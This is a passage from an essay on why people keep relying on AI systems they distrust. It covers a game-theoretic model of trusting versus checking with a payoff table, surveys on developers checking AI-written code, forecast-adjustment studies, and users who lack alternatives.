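Users have to guess at both the benefits and the harms of a system, so they can misjudge whether it is worth using. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains people feel may be illusory, or may come with the loss of skills they will want later. One of their participants, Travis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Harms are even easier to underestimate if the worst failures are the hardest to notice. A user who counts only the errors she noticed will decide too often that the system is worth using.

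### Checking the work

Third, people may keep using a system they no longer trust to be right because they trust themselves to catch its mistakes by checking. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically, with users and AI developers interacting repeatedly. Developers make either safe systems, which cost them more, or unsafe ones, for which they may pay a penalty. Users decide whether to use a system and how often to check it, and each check has a cost. The paper defines trust as checking less often, which is closer to what Lee and See would call reliance.

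These are a user's average payoffs per round over ten rounds, worked out from the model's formulas with the settings used in the paper and a cost of 0.1 per check:

| What the user does | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses it, never checks | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Checks every time and stops using it if it is unsafe | 3.90 | −0.18 |
| The same, but after three safe rounds checks only a quarter of the time | 3.95 | −0.18 |
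| The same, but after three unsafe rounds checks only a quarter of the time | 3.90 | −0.13 |
| Never uses it | 0 | 0 |

The user in the third row gives up 0.05 points with a safe system and avoids most of the harm from an unsafe one. Her approach is better than never checking unless more than about 93% of developers make safe systems. If each check took away 0.5 points instead of 0.1, her approach would be better only if fewer than about 48% did. If each check took away more than 0.72 points, it would never be better. A user who instead cuts back her checks after three unsafe rounds could still do better than one who never checks, even if each check took away up to about 1.5 points, as long as enough systems were unsafe.

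A few people who check can protect everyone else. With a penalty of 0.1, a developer earns 3.5 points per round from a safe system. An unsafe system earns the developer 3.9 points from a user who never checks but only 0.39 from a user who does, because she leaves after the first round. If everybody starts out using the system, a safe system is more profitable when more than about 11% of them check.

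How users and developers behave over time depends on the cost of checking. Bashir and colleagues simulated large populations whose members copied whatever was working. When the cost was low, all the developers ended up making safe systems. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled: users stopped checking when systems were safe, developers then cut corners, and users began checking again. At a cost of 1, most people at first used the systems without checking, developers took advantage, and use collapsed.

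The model has another stable outcome, in which everybody uses unsafe systems. It arises when users are better off with an unsafe system than with none, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of making the system safe. Users may know that the system is flawed, but they keep using it for its benefits, without checking it.

The model doesn't fully account for people like Rhonda. Its careful users abandon a system as soon as they catch it being unsafe, and each of its systems is either safe or unsafe, whereas a chatbot can be right one day and wrong the next. The model explains how someone can accept the risk of using a system without trusting it completely, but not why Rhonda returns to one that has failed.

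People also check less consistently than this explanation requires. In the Sonar survey, only 48% of developers fully agreed that they always checked AI-written code before committing it. At most 4% fully trusted the code, so at least 48% neither fully trusted it nor fully agreed that they always checked it.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 15 professional developers write code with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first instructions, not even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in an interview. They left security until they reviewed the result, when they were short of time. Several had invented their own sensible precautions, such as limiting what the assistant could do or asking it afterwards whether any security problems remained. But they trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, so they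 didn't focus their checks on the code that most needed them.

Employers can make this worse. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that companies adopt AI largely to speed up work, which leaves little time for deliberate checking, and that people learn to dismiss prompts they see repeatedly.

Some people keep using a system that has failed them but correct its output. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers react more strongly to errors from AI than to errors from traditional forecasting models with identical performance, and make larger adjustments when the AI does badly. A company that counted only how many managers still opened the AI's forecasts would not notice that they were relying on them less.

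### No better option

People may also stay because they lack alternatives. In the ethnography, participants with unpredictable lives and little support used chatbots for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, described her chatbot as an adviser and a big sister, a role she said her best friend used to fill. Only a very bad error would make her leave, because she would lose far more than someone who uses the same chatbot to proofread emails.

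Employees can also be stuck with a system because their work depends on it. A planner whose company runs its deliveries through an AI system can't easily stop using it, and after a few years may not remember how to do the job without it. Other people never chose to start using AI, and Search Engine Journal notes that many encounter AI answers inside products they already had.

This explanation is plausible but almost untested, because none of these studies compared people who had a good substitute with people who didn't. Teddy's case suggests that substitutes matter. When ChatGPT got stuck on one of his tasks, he switched to DeepSeek, a rival chatbot, which solved it at once. A survey would count him as still using AI after it failed him, even though he had dropped the system that failed for that task.
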